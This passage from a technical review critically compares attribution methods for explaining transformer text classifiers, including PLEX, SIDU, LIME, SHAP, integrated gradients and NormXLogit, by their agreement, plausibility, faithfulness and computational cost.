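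PLEX agrees with LIME and SHAP much more on the signs of word scores than on how the words rank. The abstract's figure of more than 92% agreement comes from comparing signs. On the depression task, PLEX and SHAP agreed on the sign of 91% of the words with scores of at least 0.01 in magnitude. On the emotion task, PLEX and LIME had the same top word almost 80% of the time, but their top two words overlapped by 55% and their top three by about 50%. Guessing would get half the signs right, and two methods can agree on every sign and still rank the words differently.

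The overlap with LIME rises again for longer lists, which Rahulamathavan and colleagues interpret as a converging consensus. Some of this rise is automatic because the emotion texts average 22 words. In a text of that length, two random lists of eleven words would overlap by half, and two lists of 22 words would overlap completely.

Parola and colleagues tested their two versions of SIDU only for plausibility. They averaged each method's scores over the passages that human annotators marked as relevant and over the rest of the text. The results below are for film reviews classified by BERT.

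| Method | Marked passages | Other text |
|---|---|---|
| SIDU, masks from cosine with CLS | 0.735 | 0.341 |
| SIDU, masks from persistent homology | 0.821 | 0.814 |
| SHAP | 0.583 | 0.030 |
| LIME | 0.312 | 0.011 |

They consider the cosine version closer to human reasoning than SHAP or LIME, partly because it highlights whole phrases. But its average on marked passages is high mainly because it gives high scores to everything. Adding 0.3 to every SHAP score would raise its averages to 0.883 on the marked passages and 0.330 on the rest of the text, both better than the cosine version's, without changing how the tokens rank. SHAP's scores were about 19 times as high on the marked passages as on the rest of the text, while the cosine version's were about twice as high. The pattern was the same on Canadian asylum decisions. These results don't show whether the cosine masks identify the words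 that BERT used.

### Comparisons between established methods

Mariotti and colleagues compared six methods on DistilBERT classifiers, using mosaics of sentences from different classes. The score is the share of the attribution that has the right sign for its sentence, so chance is about 0.5.

| Method | SST-2 | IMDB | Emotion in tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.918 | 0.830 | 0.943 |
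| LIME | 0.902 | 0.852 | 0.845 |

The other four methods (plain gradients, gradient times input, DeepLIFT and Gradient SHAP) all scored about 0.5. Mariotti and colleagues rate integrated gradients best overall, though LIME was ahead on IMDB. Integrated gradients did well with every baseline they tried, and best with the unknown-word token.

The result for plain gradients was predictable. To keep the sign, Mariotti and colleagues averaged the derivatives over an embedding's dimensions. The sign of that average shows whether the classifier's output would rise or fall if every number in the embedding increased by the same small amount, and such a change has no particular connection with the word's meaning.

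The failure of gradient times input is harder to reconcile with the NormXLogit experiments, where the method nearly matched integrated gradients on DeBERTa. Both results could hold if gradient times input finds influential tokens but often gives them the wrong sign. Such errors would affect the mosaic test, which depends on the sign, but not the NormXLogit experiments, because Abbasi and colleagues discarded it.

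Gradient SHAP's result looks more like a problem with its settings. The method averages gradients at random points between a baseline and the text, with added noise, so it estimates much the same quantity as integrated gradients. Mariotti and colleagues increased the number of samples until the scores added up to the change in output within 1%, but scores can have the right total even when individually they are mostly noise.

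Attribution methods can also be compared by how much they agree. Díaz Esteban-Herreros, Muñoz-Valero and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification*, applied SHAP, LIME, occlusion, gradient times input and attention times its gradient to a model that had not been trained on the task. For each abstract, the model judged whether the text entailed descriptions of five disease categories. The researchers listed the 20 tokens with the largest absolute scores under each method. For each pair of methods, they divided the number of tokens in both lists by the number in at least one. Two lists with ten tokens in common therefore score 0.33.

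The methods agreed strongly on the four specific categories, such as cancers and heart disease, for which the model found between 74.5% and 85.7% of the abstracts. They agreed much less on the category for general conditions, where the model found only 6% of the abstracts and labelled about a third as cancer. Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues conclude that agreement reflects the model's certainty. This is plausible. A word such as "carcinoma" can rank at the top under any method, but in an abstract without such words, many tokens have nearly equal scores, so small differences determine which ones are listed.

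Agreement between methods is still weak evidence of faithfulness. SHAP and LIME both remove tokens, so they may share errors. Occlusion measured changes in a probability, while gradient times input used a logit, and that difference alone could explain some of the disagreement.

Eshuijs and colleagues needed no reference explanation because they looked for the planted actor names inside GPT-2. They computed the dot product between the vector that each attention head adds at the final position, where the model predicts the label, and the difference between the two labels' output vectors. This is similar to a contrastive LogAt score, but it measures what a component contributes to the decision rather than what a token's own vector contains. One head in the last layer stood out because it attended more to the planted names than to random ones and pushed the prediction further towards a label.

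To check this, they ran reviews containing a random name and inserted the activations that the "bad" actor's name had produced along the path to a few such heads. In positive reviews, the "bad" actor's name lowered accuracy by 19.5 percentage points, and the inserted activations lowered it by 11.0. In negative reviews, the name raised accuracy by 16.6 points and the activations raised it by 11.4. The path therefore carries more than half of the name's effect. Their attribution method, Head-based Token Attribution, traces these heads' contributions back to the input tokens. They report that it detects the planted names effectively, and that switching off the heads involved greatly weakens the names' influence with little effect on the rest of the classification.

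### What the methods cost

Abbasi and colleagues timed five methods on BERT, first on one text at a time and then in the largest batches that fit in 48 gigabytes of memory. The table gives seconds per text.

| Method | 40 tokens | 512 tokens | 512 tokens, in large batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| NormXLogit | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.0005 |
| Saliency | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.0076 |
| Gradient times input | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.0081 |
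| Integrated gradients | 0.82 | 1.79 | 1.41 |
| DecompX | 0.39 | 2.36 | 2.36 |

The times for single texts are mostly fixed overhead, since NormXLogit takes less than a thousandth of a second per text in batches. The last column is more informative for anyone explaining a whole dataset. Much of the difference in that column comes from memory. A batch could hold 750 texts with NormXLogit, 100 with saliency, two with integrated gradients and only one with DecompX, which stores a separate vector for every pair of tokens.

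NormXLogit is 15 times as fast as saliency when both run in batches. Arithmetic explains only about a threefold difference, because saliency adds a backward pass, which requires about twice as much arithmetic as a forward pass. Larger batches may explain the rest, as well as much of LDAV's similar lead over saliency.

Rahulamathavan and colleagues report that PLEX takes 0.52 seconds for a short sentence, while LIME or SHAP takes 5.67 seconds with 256 altered copies. For a longer sentence, PLEX takes 0.55 seconds, while LIME or SHAP takes 113 seconds with 8,192 copies. Their claim that PLEX reduces computation by four orders of magnitude reflects only the 8,192 copies it doesn't process. They also say that the computation required by LIME and SHAP grows exponentially with sentence length, but they used more copies for longer sentences, so their timings don't distinguish the effect of length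 from the effect of the number of copies.

Training PLEX with LIME scores takes about seven hours per classifier. If PLEX then saves 5.15 seconds per sentence, it must explain about 4,900 sentences to make up for the training time. The real number may be higher, because LIME scored the 2,400 training sentences for the emotion task in about an hour, or 1.5 seconds each. At that speed, PLEX would need to explain about 26,000 sentences.

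Contrast-CAT took 2.1 seconds per SST-2 sentence and TIS took 22.7, in Han and colleagues' tests on a smaller graphics card.

### Which rankings hold

DecompX's lead over NormXLogit and the gradient methods is the most consistent result. It held for both comprehensiveness and sufficiency on all three classification datasets, though only on BERT. On STS-B, where DecompX had no classification head to use, NormXLogit beat it on comprehensiveness.

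The other rankings vary with the metric, model and dataset. NormXLogit scores better than gradient methods on comprehensiveness but usually worse on sufficiency. Gradient methods beat random order with BERT and DeBERTa, but not with Llama 2 on SST-2. Integrated gradients ranks above LIME on some datasets and below it on others, as in Babiker's experiments.

The new methods NormXLogit and Contrast-CAT have not been compared with the older perturbation methods LIME and SHAP on the same classifier, which is the largest gap in the evidence. Abbasi and colleagues left out LIME and SHAP because they consider gradient methods more faithful, but on Mariotti and colleagues' mosaics LIME nearly matched integrated gradients and far outperformed the simpler gradient methods.

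| Method | Access needed | Passes per text | Did well | Did badly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NormXLogit | Embeddings, final vectors, output layer | One forward | Comprehensiveness on all three models | Sufficiency, above all on sentence pairs |
| DecompX | All weights and activations | One forward, with a vector per pair of tokens | Both measures on BERT | Time and memory on long texts |
| PLEX | Final vectors | One forward, after training on LIME or SHAP scores | Word removal, about level with LIME and SHAP | Agreement with LIME beyond the top word |
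| SIDU, cosine masks | Final vectors, control over masking | One forward, plus one per mask | Higher scores on marked passages than elsewhere | High scores on unmarked text |
| Contrast-CAT | Activations, gradients, attention | One forward and backward, plus 30 forward per token | Deletion tests on five models | Small lead without its own deletion tests |
| Attention times its gradient | Attention, gradients | One forward and backward | Level with Contrast-CAT if reversed | Last as published |
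| Gradient times input | Gradients | One forward and backward | Sufficiency on DeBERTa | Chance level on mosaics |
| Integrated gradients | Gradients | 25 to 50 forward and backward | Mosaics, sufficiency on BERT and DeBERTa | Below random on SST-2 with Llama 2 |
| LIME | Inputs and outputs | Hundreds to thousands forward | Mosaics, especially IMDB | Time |
| SHAP | Inputs and outputs | Hundreds to thousands forward | Separating marked passages from other text | Time |
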